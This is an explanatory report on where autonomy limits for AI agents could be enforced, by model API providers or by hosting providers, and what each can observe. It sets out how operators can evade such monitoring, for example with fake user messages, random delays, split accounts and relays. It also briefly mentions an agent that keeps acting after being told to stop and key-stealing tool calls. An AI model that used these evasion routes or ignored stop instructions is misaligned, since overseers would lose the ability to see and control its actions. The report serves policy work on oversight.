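# Limiting autonomous AI agents at the model API or at the hosting provider

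## What are the parts of an agent loop, and who runs each one?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly calling a language model and acting on the answers. It uses the model's text to run commands, open web pages, send messages or spend money, whereas a chatbot returns the text for a person to read. The agent then calls the model again with the results. The strongest current models can keep this up for a long time. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable generally available model, describes engineering work that runs for days, with one lead agent coordinating hundreds or even more than a thousand others.

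That independence is useful but also worrying. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that an agent with no person in the loop may take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices. This concern has led to interest in autonomy restrictions, which are rules that limit how long, how widely or with how little human approval an agent may act. The obvious candidates to enforce these rules are the companies that sell access to the models and those that rent out the computers on which agents run. Which of them is better placed to do so depends on how an agent's work is divided between machines and who controls each machine.

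### One turn of the loop

The program around the model is the scaffold, also called a harness. It runs the loop, keeps the agent's memory and carries out its actions. Chan and colleagues do not count a language model on its own as an agent. Scaffolding makes it more of an agent by adding memory, planning and access to outside tools.

When a programmer asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix a failing test, for example, the scaffold combines the request with standing instructions and a list of available tools into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The trained model is then run on the prompt to produce an output, a step called inference. According to InfoQ (2026), the output can contain reasoning, such as the steps of a plan, and tool calls, which are structured requests for the scaffold to do something. The first tool call might be a command to run the test. The scaffold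 runs it, adds the call and the resulting error message to the prompt, and sends everything to the model again. The next output might be a command to open a file, and the one after that an edit. The loop ends when the model returns a closing message for the user.

The scaffold carries out the actions that the model proposes. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* lists the scaffold's duties as executing commands, collecting outputs, managing permissions and deciding when the loop is done. An autonomy restriction is meant to govern the last two, but the operator, the person or organisation that starts the agent and pays for it, has often written the scaffold or can edit it.

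The model keeps nothing from one call to the next unless the service around it stores the conversation. DigitalOcean's *Serverless Inference Overview* says that the company's service keeps no sessions and that each request must include the full context. The prompt therefore grows with every turn. Providers measure it in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens for one call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* says that one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls and fill the window, so the scaffold also has to manage what stays in the prompt.

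Resending the history makes long runs expensive. If the first prompt holds *c* tokens and each turn adds *d*, then *n* turns send *nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total, which grows with the square of the number of turns. A loop that starts at 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per turn sends 5.95 million tokens over 100 turns, although its last prompt is only 109,000 tokens long. Scaffolds reduce this total by cutting or summarising old material. Providers lower the cost through prompt caching, in which they store the processed form of the opening text that many calls share and charge less for reusing it.

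### Two businesses under one name

A scaffold needs so little computing power that a laptop can run it. The program passes text back and forth, waits for replies and occasionally runs a command. Running a large model takes specialised chips called GPUs, often several in one machine. Companies that supply computing for either purpose are commonly called "hosting providers", although their businesses otherwise have little in common.

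The scaffold host supplies the ordinary computer. It may be a large cloud company, a small server firm or the operator at home. The GPU host rents out the chips. DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, does both, at very different prices. Its *Simple, predictable pricing for virtual machines* lists the smallest ordinary server at $4 a month. Its *Droplet Pricing* lists a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips at $35.76 an hour. Renting that server for 30 days costs about $25,700, more than six thousand times as much as the smallest one.

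A model API provider is a company that runs a model on machines it controls and sells access request by request. (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.) DigitalOcean also does this. Its *Inference Pricing* lists models that the company runs itself and models from Anthropic and OpenAI that it resells at the developers' published rates. DigitalOcean also has a router, a service that passes each request to one of many models through a single account.

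A model developer can also host agents. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Managed Agents, a product in which Anthropic hosts the agent's session for 8 cents per hour of running time, plus the charge for tokens. Some tools, such as web search, also run on the provider's side. A rule therefore has to name the role it applies to, because one addressed to "hosting companies" or "AI companies" would cover several different activities at once.

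### Four ways to put an agent together

Which of these roles an outside company fills depends on which model the operator chooses. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, so others can use it only through a service. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 series are closed. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Open-weight models are good enough for companies to sell them for agent work.

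A control point is a company or technical layer at which someone can enforce a rule because the activity has to pass through it. Leaving aside the websites and services on which an agent acts, the control points in the four common arrangements are these:

| Arrangement | Who runs the scaffold's computer | Who runs the model | Control points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own machine, closed API | The operator | The model API provider | The model API provider |
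| Rented server, closed API | A scaffold host | The model API provider | The model API provider and the scaffold host |
| Open-weight model through an inference service | The operator or a scaffold host | Any company that offers the model | That company, its GPU host if it rents chips, and the scaffold host if there is one |
| Open-weight model on the operator's own or rented chips | The operator, a scaffold host or the GPU host | The operator | The GPU host if the operator rents the chips, and the scaffold host if there is one |

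When an operator runs a scaffold on a home computer and calls a closed model, the model provider is the only company involved that could enforce anything. Moving the scaffold to a rented server adds a scaffold host, but the host has little control because the operator can move to another host or back home without changing the model. The closed model is harder to replace. However, the company that knows the customer is sometimes not the one that developed the model. Anthropic sells its models through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud as well as directly, and describes these as partner-operated platforms where the cloud company sends the invoice. DigitalOcean also bills operators who buy Claude through it, unless they use their own Anthropic key, in which case Anthropic bills them directly.

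With an open-weight model, the inference service still receives every request, just as Anthropic or OpenAI would for its own models, but other services can offer the same model. Together AI's *Pricing* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same prices DigitalOcean charges. If one of these services cuts off an operator, the operator can use the same model through the other at the same price per token, and the model's developer has no technical means of preventing this.

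Operators who run the model themselves don't need an inference service. If they rent chips, they still depend on a GPU host. If they own the chips and run the scaffold on their own machines, the loop involves no other company until the agent uses an outside website or service.

### What the model costs and what the server costs

An agent on a cheap rented server might make 200 model calls a day, each with 50,000 tokens of input and a 1,000-token answer. Its input would total 10 million tokens a day, or roughly 7.5 million words. If spread evenly over 24 hours, the calls would come 7.2 minutes apart.

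Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. At those rates, input costs $80 a day and output $8, or $2,640 in total over 30 days. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the same list prices for prompts of this length, so the total would be the same.

Caching lowers the cost a good deal if the operator sets it up properly. This estimate assumes that 40,000 of the 50,000 tokens stay the same from call to call (instructions, tool descriptions, long-term notes) and 10,000 are new, the same proportion Anthropic uses in a worked example. Anthropic offers a five-minute cache and a one-hour cache. With calls 7.2 minutes apart, the five-minute cache lapses every time, and because writing to it costs 1.25 times the normal input price, the daily input bill would rise from $80 to $96. Writing to the one-hour cache costs double the normal price, but each later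 read costs only 20 cents per million tokens. One write at the start of the day costs 64 cents, the 199 reads after it cost $1.59, and the new tokens cost $16. With output included, the total is about $26 a day, or about $790 a month. If the scaffold had to rewrite the cache every hour, the daily total would be about $41.

The same arithmetic for other models in DigitalOcean's list of 1 December 2026, assuming one cache write a day, gives a wide spread:

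| Model | Type | 30 days without caching | 30 days with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $2,640 | $790 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $1,320 | $420 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | $660 | $230 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Closed | $33 | $12 |

The server costs much less than the model. DigitalOcean's basic machines start at $4 a month with half a gigabyte of memory. One with four gigabytes costs $24, and the largest, with sixteen, costs $96. Hetzner, a German server company, has listed its CX23 server at €5.49 a month before tax since June 2026, but customers could not order it on 13 October, according to Bitdoze's *Hetzner Cloud Pricing 2026* (2026). Even with the $24 machine, an operator using Fable 5.2 pays 110 times as much for the model as for the server, or about 33 times as much with caching.

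With the cheapest models, the gap between the model bill and the server bill nearly disappears. An operator who runs this agent on Haiku 5.5 with caching pays about $12 a month for the model, the same as for a two-gigabyte server. A large model bill is therefore a sign of heavy use of a strong model, and many agents will never produce one. With any model, the token charge depends on the number of turns, while the server costs the same whether the agent makes two calls a day or 200.

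Renting chips for this one agent would cost far more than using a model through an API. DigitalOcean says it planned to serve Kimi K3, an earlier model in the Kimi series, on eight-chip servers built with Nvidia's B300 or AMD's MI350X. Its lowest list price for such a server is $24 an hour, or $576 a day, on spot terms that let the company take the machine back at two hours' notice. Without caching, the agent would spend $22 a day on Kimi K3.1 Pro through the API. About 26 agents of this size would have to share the server before renting it cost no more than the API, or about 75 if they all used caching well. Smaller open-weight models need much less hardware, and some run on a good home computer. For large models, price alone is a strong reason for a small operator to use someone else's inference service.

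### Kinds of restriction

Proposals for limiting agents range from light conditions to prohibition, and they ask different things of whoever enforces them.

*Caps on turns, usage or running time.* Chan and colleagues mention usage caps for particular users or agents, and limits on the lifetimes of certain agents. They note that a user can get around a lifetime limit by starting a second agent with the same inputs and memory as the first. To enforce the limit, an enforcer would have to recognise the second agent as a continuation of the first. Agents that start other agents raise a similar problem, and Chan and colleagues write that no method yet exists for determining when an agent has done so.

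An agent could be required to pause for the user's approval before some actions, such as making a purchase above a set amount or using a great deal of computing power. Chan and colleagues compare this with a bank that suspends an account when it suspects fraud. The agent can still act alone below the threshold, so the rule's effect depends heavily on where the threshold is set.

*Identification.* An agent could include an identifier when it deals with others, for instance in the header of a request to a bank. Chan and colleagues propose letting developers and others attach an "agent card" to the identifier, listing such details as the agent's goals, its permissions and the people responsible for it. If victims reported a scam, a regulator could trace the identifier to the company serving the agent and ask the company to investigate or shut the agent down.

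Under *vetted access*, the provider reserves some abilities for customers it has checked. Anthropic already does this for cybersecurity and biology. Safeguards on Fable 5.2 send many queries on these subjects to less capable models, and security teams and life scientists can apply to verification programmes for looser settings. A provider could require similar verification for long unattended runs.

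A ban on fully autonomous agents would forbid operators to run a loop in which no person approves anything. Such a rule would be fairly easy to write but harder to apply, because full autonomy is a property of the scaffold. A supervised agent and an unsupervised one can run on the same kind of server, call the same model and make the same tool calls, and differ only in whether the scaffold waits for a person's approval. The operator can remove that wait in a minute. A ban that applied only to operators would restrain only those who obeyed the law or were reported. To reach anyone else, it would have to place duties on a company whose services the loop uses, and there may be no such company if the operator runs a downloaded model on privately owned chips.

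The difficulty extends beyond bans. Law and economics offer remedies, such as monitoring and enforcement, for problems that arise when one party acts on behalf of another. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that the usual remedies will be effective for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

### The division of oversight in Chan et al.

The idea of sorting overseers by their position in the supply chain comes from the 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues, and most of the distinctions above build on it. The paper is about visibility, defined as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. It examines three ways to get this information: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Monitoring works best for violations of clear rules, such as a usage cap or a forbidden tool, because the overseer has to judge on the spot. Logs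 are useful for harms that can be recognised only later. The paper presents all three as options for further study and does not call for their immediate adoption.

Chan and colleagues use "deployer" to mean a company that runs an agent, or the model at its centre, and serves it to users. A deployer has access to the system's inputs and outputs by default, so it can attach identifiers, monitor the system and keep logs. They expect deployers to account for a substantial fraction of agent activity, because the most capable models were available only through deployers when they wrote, and because using a deployer may be more convenient than running a system oneself.

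Compute providers, the companies that supply the hardware, have a role when users run agents without a deployer. The paper suggests that they identify large deployments by the resources they use and ask those customers to prove they have visibility measures in place. Chan and colleagues worry, however, that because a few companies dominate the market, monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. Tool and service providers, such as banks and booking sites, can refuse agents that lack an identifier. Chan acknowledges in a summary of the paper, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, that oversight becomes much harder when no deployer has access to the inputs and outputs.

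The paper defines a "compute provider" as whoever maintains the hardware on which an AI system operates, which includes both the scaffold host and the GPU host. Choosing between model companies and hosting companies requires separating these two kinds of host. The paper's proposed test, a conspicuous consumption of computing power, can work for a GPU host, whose customer may be renting eight chips at $24 an hour or more. It fails for a scaffold host, because the agent that reads 10 million tokens a day does its heavy computing at the model provider, and its rented server looks like any other $4 server.

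## What can a model API provider see of an agent loop?

A model provider can see each call in detail because it processes every token its customers' agents read and needs the text in readable form to do so. But its view has gaps because of the way scaffolds work, contracts that limit what the provider may keep, and resellers that stand between the provider and the operator.

### One request, taken apart

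Suppose that the agent in the cost example above, which makes 200 calls a day, answers email for a small online shop. Each request then has these parts:

| Part | In the shop's agent | What the provider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions: answer customers, refund up to $50, do not wait for confirmation | The agent's purpose, and often how much freedom the operator intends |
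| Tool definitions | Descriptions of tools for reading mail, sending mail and paying refunds | What the agent can attempt |
| History | Earlier messages and the model's earlier tool calls | The steps so far, if the scaffold has kept them |
| Tool results | A customer's email, or a notice that a refund went through | What the scaffold reports about the outside world |
| Account | The key that links the request to a paying customer, and sometimes a code for an end user | Who pays |
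| Time and network address | The moment of arrival and the address of the rented server | The rhythm of the calls and the name of the scaffold host |

The provider also sees the model's answer, because its machines produce it. If the model proposes a $30 refund, the provider has that tool call before the scaffold does. Chan and colleagues point out that a company that supplies a tool sees much less, because it sees only requests to its own service. The shop's payment company would see the refund but not the email that led to it.

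Whether the provider can observe the action itself depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists the tools for running commands, editing files and operating a browser as client-side, so the scaffold runs them on the customer's machines. Anthropic receives only the text or screenshots that the scaffold sends back. Anthropic runs some other tools itself, including web search and a container for executing code, and can observe their actions directly.

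### Resent history and stored sessions

A scaffold that keeps its own history resends it with every call, so a single request contains a record of the run so far. A provider could read the earlier steps from an agent's 150th call alone, and count how many the agent had taken since a person last wrote something. The record is incomplete if the scaffold has cut or summarised old material, as most must on long runs.

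The record includes model reasoning that only the provider can read. OpenAI returns this reasoning to the scaffold in encrypted form, and the scaffold sends it back with the next call. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, an article from the software company Mozilla AI, describes similar arrangements at Anthropic and Google. The agent's operator can store the encrypted blocks but cannot read them or pass them to another company's model.

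A scaffold can also leave the history with the provider. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, so the scaffold can send just the new material with the identifier of the previous response. OpenAI's Conversations feature gives the whole exchange a lasting identifier and has no 30-day limit. Either way, OpenAI can tell which calls belong together, though it still charges for the earlier input tokens. Anthropic has a short-lived equivalent, message threads, which it holds in memory and deletes within an hour of their last use. In Claude Managed Agents, where Anthropic hosts the session, transcripts remain until the customer deletes them.

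Operators choose among these arrangements, and many keep the history themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the most detailed account in the sources of a provider's own traffic, says that the company has no reliable way to link independent API requests into sessions. Yet in a simple loop, each request begins with the text of the previous one. Prompt caching depends on recognising such shared openings, and Anthropic keeps cryptographic hashes of them in memory until the cache expires.

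Several common designs would defeat this kind of matching. A scaffold may rewrite its history to save money, start a new conversation for each task, or give work to sub-agents that have their own prompts. There would also be false matches. If the shop's scaffold opened a new conversation for every email, the conversations would all begin with the same instructions, and the provider could not easily tell one agent working all day from many people using the same software.

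### Signs that nobody is present

The timing of calls is the clearest sign that an agent is working on its own. Calls that arrive every few minutes through the night and the weekend probably don't come from someone approving each step, because a person reading and clicking leaves irregular gaps. But regular timing is weak evidence of danger. In Anthropic's data, agents that wake at fixed intervals to check whether a computer system is healthy scored 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and only 1.1 for risk.

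If the provider stores the session or receives the full history, it can tell how long a run is. Otherwise it sees only the account's total activity, which may combine several agents.

A long stretch of tool calls with no human message is another sign. Each message carries a source label, but the scaffold supplies it, so a script can send "continue" as a user message. Text from a real person may also mislead. The shop's agent reads customer emails all day, and none of those customers supervises it. Anthropic had the same problem when measuring human involvement, because many transcripts contained text from people who were not steering the agent.

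Sometimes the system prompt makes clear that an agent is running unattended, because it tells the model not to wait for confirmation. An operator who wanted to avoid a rule would delete that sentence, and could easily add random delays and fake user messages. These signs are therefore useful for estimating how common unattended agents are and for finding operators who don't try to hide them, but they are weak evidence against operators who do.

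Other facts never reach the provider, such as whether a person approved an action. The scaffold sends back the same tool result whether or not someone clicked "yes". Anthropic also acknowledges that people may later review the work of an agent that looks autonomous at the API, and that the company cannot observe this review.

The provider also knows what a tool did only from what the scaffold reports. Anthropic could not determine whether the financial trades its models ordered took place, or tell real actions from tests. One group of tool calls involved hidden code for stealing access keys. Its average risk score was 6.0, the highest among the examples Anthropic published, but the company believes that many apparent data thefts were security evaluations. A rule that automatically cut off agents on such evidence would block many researchers.

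Reading the scaffold's code would settle some of these questions. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes scoring that code against a taxonomy without running the agent. A provider that sells only model access receives the prompts the code produces and has to infer the rest.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, used two kinds of data to get round this problem. For breadth, Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude examine each one separately. Claude read the call's context, scored its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and judged whether a person was involved. For depth, Anthropic studied its own coding agent, Claude Code, whose sessions it can follow from beginning to end because it writes the scaffold.

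In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible. Software engineering accounted for almost half of all calls.

The 73% figure matters most for autonomy restrictions. In the other 27%, about 270,000 calls in the sample, Claude found no sign of a person or could not tell. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved but sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. These bounds apply only to people who appear in the transcript. Supervisors who work entirely outside it would raise the true figure, and Anthropic cannot count them.

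Human involvement was also lower on harder tasks. Claude identified it in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. All these percentages count tool calls, so an agent that makes a thousand calls counts a thousand times as much as one that makes a single call. A regulator therefore cannot use them to determine what share of agents or operators works unsupervised.

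In the Claude Code data, a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic thinks a rapid influx of new users and a return to ordinary work after the holidays may explain the fall.

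Claude Code usage also shows why an approval setting is a poor measure of supervision. New users let the agent proceed without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening. Anthropic concludes that rules should not require approval of every action. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the data do at least show that people can use automatic approval and still supervise the agent.

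These figures are old for this field and predate Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. They also cover interactive sessions, which would leave out runs that a script starts with nobody at the keyboard. A later Anthropic study examined about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people up to April 2026, but these were also interactive Claude Code sessions. Whole-session data are missing for the unattended agents that a restriction would mainly target.

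### What zero data retention takes away

A provider can learn more from traffic if it can review that traffic later. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, responses and the outputs of automated classifiers. Many business customers do not want their text stored, so OpenAI and Anthropic offer zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store a customer's inputs and outputs after answering. OpenAI must approve customers for this, and Anthropic arranges it through its sales team.

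Providers still keep some data under zero-retention arrangements. Anthropic may keep flagged material for up to two years, and it also keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Its arrangement does not cover features that need storage, including Managed Agents. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report them.

Zero retention mainly prevents a provider from connecting one request with another. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers judged each interaction separately. It gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop, which such checks can miss. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden request, hoping one will succeed.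 Each variation on its own may look like an ordinary failed attempt.

For this reason Anthropic made its strongest models an exception. Since June 2026 it has required 30 days' retention for what it calls Covered Models on every platform that sells them. These now include every Fable and Mythos model from version 5 to 5.2. Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored text by default. A small group of reviewers can read it in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log they cannot alter.

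Customers in regulated industries objected, and both companies have been building a compromise. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's software analyses a moving window of traffic there and sends warnings to the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic's staff. While it prepares the system, Anthropic is giving eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also examines related requests together. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide on enforcement.

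A bank whose access key has been stolen will want Anthropic's warning and will act on it. Under an autonomy rule, though, a warning would achieve nothing if the operator had deliberately left the agent running without supervision.

Zero retention would weaken limits on run length less than it weakens abuse detection. The provider still has to count tokens for billing, so it knows how heavily each account uses the service and when. If the scaffold resends its history, an automated check can also look for the last human message while the model is processing the request, without storing any text. Anthropic's study showed that a model can make this judgement, with some errors. But the provider loses the ability to link conversations that start afresh, or to reconstruct a run after someone reports harm.

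### Privacy law

Privacy law shapes these contracts but rarely forbids monitoring outright. For example, Anthropic's service for organisations covered by HIPAA, the American law on health records, adds encryption, access controls and audit logs, and does not require immediate deletion. Banks and law firms work under rules that restrict who may read certain documents, so review by someone at an AI company may be a problem for them even if storing the documents is not.

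Rules about where data may be kept can also leave a provider with less data for detecting long unattended runs. OpenAI lets customers choose the region where it stores their data, for example to satisfy a local rule. For Canada, India, Japan and several other places, the customer must first have zero retention or a related arrangement called Modified Abuse Monitoring, both of which exclude nearly all customer text from the abuse logs.

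Privacy limits also prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying API traffic themselves, so they relied on Claude's classifications and checked them against internal data.

### Many accounts, many users

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that serious misuse can be spread over several accounts. If a provider allowed 150 calls a day per account, the shop's agent could make 200 by sending 100 through each of two accounts. To detect this, the provider would have to compare the accounts' payment details, network addresses or prompts. Under zero retention, it could not compare prompts after each request ended.

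One account can also serve thousands of people, because a company that builds a product on a model usually sends all its customers' requests under its own key. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends adding a safety identifier, a scrambled version of a username or email address that stays the same for each person. OpenAI can then act against one user without cutting off the whole company. But the identifier is optional, and the provider depends on the company to assign it honestly. Anthropic offers user profiles, in which a business can record information about its end customers.

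An operator can also divide work between providers, for example by using Claude to plan a project and a GPT model to write the code. Anthropic would see the plan and OpenAI would see the execution. Each company encrypts its model's reasoning, so neither could read the other's even if the scaffold passed it along. To reassemble the run, the companies would have to share information about a customer's traffic, and many customers have paid them not to keep that information.

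### Clouds, routers and coding products

When an application developer resells access to a model, the company running the model can see the text without knowing who the customer is. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sort usage information by who normally holds it. The company running the model can report usage volumes by industry or region. The application developer knows what a request is for and how heavily the application relies on tools, which they suggest as an indicator of its potential for autonomy. They add that users and application developers often expect privacy from the company that runs the model.

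The main channels for today's closed models divide the work as follows:

| Channel | Who holds any stored text | Who knows the customer | Who monitors for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from Anthropic or OpenAI | The developer, or the customer under the newer arrangements | The developer knows the account holder, who knows its own users | The developer |
| Claude Platform on AWS, Microsoft Foundry, and the Anthropic-managed service on Google Cloud | Anthropic | The cloud company sells the access, and Anthropic deals with the customer over data terms | Anthropic |
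| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS, with extra conditions from Anthropic for Covered Models |
| The Google-managed service on Google Cloud | Google | Google | Google's terms apply, with the same extra conditions |
| OpenRouter | The company running the model, under its own policy | OpenRouter | Mostly the company running the model |
| A coding product such as Zed | Usually nobody, except for Covered Models | The product's maker | Mostly the company running the model |

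Amazon sells Claude through two channels that are easy to confuse. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic is the data processor, the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf, and its usual retention policy applies. On Bedrock, the processor is AWS. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS runs each model developer's models in accounts the developer cannot enter. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that automated systems may look for violations of AWS's terms or the developer's, and that AWS staff normally have no access to the text. So when an operator runs an agent on one of the less powerful Claude models through Bedrock, Anthropic does not see the requests, and only AWS could recognise an unattended loop.

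Anthropic has required more for Covered Models. When Fable 5 launched in June, AWS required customers to turn on a setting that let it share data with Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that prompts and outputs would go to Anthropic for 30 days and that its staff could review them. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the retained data stays in AWS. Either the arrangement changed after the launch or Anthropic examines the data within AWS. In either case, Anthropic made monitoring a condition of selling its model through another company, and a regulator could ask for something similar.

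Google also has two versions, one managed by Anthropic and one managed by Google on the Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI). On the Agent Platform, retained text from Covered Models stays in Google's environment. In Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic is the processor, even though customers set retention through their Microsoft subscription. A rule addressed to "the cloud provider" would therefore cover the company that holds the logs on Bedrock but not on Foundry.

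Routers divide this information more sharply between companies. OpenRouter stores details such as token counts and response times for each request, but by default it doesn't keep the text. The company running the model receives the text and applies its own retention policy, but it doesn't receive the customer's name. When a provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends a scrambled code. This code can distinguish individual end users if the customer supplies identifiers for them; otherwise, everyone using that customer's account shares one code. For the shop's agent, OpenRouter would know who was paying and how regularly the calls came, while Anthropic would know what the agent was doing. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar code that customers of its gateway can pass to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

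A provider can use these codes to block a particular user, but not to find out who the user is. To find out whether a person was responsible for a long-running agent, the provider would have to ask the router, which might have to ask its own customer.

The maker of a coding product writes the scaffold, so it can know whether the user approved a command and whether the agent was running with its window closed. A model provider has to guess both. The maker might not keep that information, however. Zed's *AI Privacy* says that the code editor does not retain prompts by default and that its agreements require model providers to delete them too, unless a provider insists on keeping them for safety. For most models sold this way, no company involved keeps a transcript. Cognition, which sells autonomous coding agents, said it welcomed Anthropic's new safeguards because "customer data and identities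 never leave our side."

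## What can a hosting provider see of an agent loop?

A hosting provider knows who rents a machine and how heavily it is used, but normally does not read the data it processes. A scaffold host therefore has little evidence that a customer is running an agent. A GPU host can often tell that a customer is running a large model, but not what the customer uses it for.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, listed the information that companies renting out AI chips collect. They relied on interviews and on the privacy policies of six companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Much of the list also fits ordinary servers:

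| Information | Scaffold host | GPU host |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment details, login times and network addresses | The same |
| Machine | Size and hours rented | Number and type of chips, hours rented, links between servers |
| Activity | Processor load, which is low for a scaffold | Power draw, chip use, traffic between servers |
| Outside traffic | Addresses contacted, times and volume | The same |
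| Prompts, answers and tool calls | Normally not available | Normally not available, even though the model runs on the host's chips |
| A person's approval of an action | Not available | Not available |

Customers can give false names and addresses, but they can hardly falsify the record of which machines they rented and for how long.

### An agent's traffic from a rented server

Suppose the online shop runs its email agent on a $4 server. Each prompt holds 50,000 tokens, or roughly 200 kilobytes of text at four characters per token. The agent's 200 calls a day therefore send about 40 megabytes, an average of less than 500 bytes a second. Over 30 days, that adds up to 1.2 gigabytes, less than a typical high-definition film. The answers add less than a megabyte of text a day.

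The shop's website would send as much data by showing its visitors 200 medium-sized photographs. Prompt caching does not change the figure, because the scaffold still sends the whole text. If the model provider stores the conversation and the scaffold sends only the 10,000 new tokens, the daily total falls to about 8 megabytes. Processor use doesn't reveal the agent either, because the scaffold spends most of its time waiting for replies. An agent opens its own connections, while a web server mostly answers connections from visitors, but backup programs and software updates also open their own.

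The scaffold encrypts each request before it leaves the server, and only the model API provider can decrypt it. The host sees where the packets go, when, and how large they are.

The text is readable inside the server, and the host usually controls the software that runs a rented virtual server. Policy is the main thing keeping the host's staff out. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology) describes these policies at the three largest cloud companies. Amazon promises not to access customer content without consent unless the law requires it, and Microsoft denies its staff access by default. Google's terms are less explicit and allow it to process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services.

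### Connections to a known model API

The addresses a server contacts are the best clue a scaffold host has. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) examines a similar problem, how a company can find unapproved agents on its employees' Windows laptops. It notes that Anthropic publishes address ranges reserved for its API. A host could therefore list every server that connects to Anthropic without decrypting their traffic.

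Other model services are harder to recognise because they share addresses with unrelated websites through content-delivery networks, companies that relay traffic for many sites. To identify these services, the host also needs their names. It can get a name if the server looks it up through the host's own system, or if the name is sent unencrypted when the connection opens. A newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, encrypts the name during that opening step.

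Operators can also send requests through a router, or through a relay with an innocuous name. Many scaffolds let them change the route by editing one setting. Canale and Soulis's catalogue of services that agents contact has 184 entries, including 25 for routers and similar resellers and 7 for relays. An earlier version lacked one of Anthropic's two address ranges, which shows how easily such a list becomes outdated.

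A large cloud company may also sell the model. If the shop rents its server from Amazon and calls Claude through Bedrock, Amazon runs both the scaffold's server and the model. Amazon could in principle connect its records from the two, although its promises to customers limit what it may do with those records.

Even a certain match shows only that some program on the server contacts a model. The program might be a chatbot on the shop's website, a translation tool, or a coding assistant whose user approves every command. Canale and Soulis argue that observers need to know both that the program contacts a model and that it acts on the machine, for example by running commands. Its actions are not enough evidence by themselves, because every agent could have a "behavioural twin", an ordinary program that runs the same commands and makes the same pattern of connections, but to a service unrelated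 to AI.

The test used one workstation with 12 artificial agents, 3 other AI programs and 9 harmless workloads, and each run was repeated five times. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin as an agent. The paper's own detector, which also checked the identity of the remote service, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs. The test is too small to give reliable error rates, but it shows which information matters. The detector ran on the workstation, where it could see which program had opened each connection and what else that program had started. A scaffold host that watches only the network can see the connections but not the programs that opened them.

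Packet sizes and timing might reveal some of the rest. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on encrypted traffic from 60,000 exchanges with ten models and 2,838 runs by teams of agents. Without decrypting anything, the classifiers identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the kind of task a team was doing with up to 90.7% accuracy. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) could usually tell which of 50 agents a person was using.

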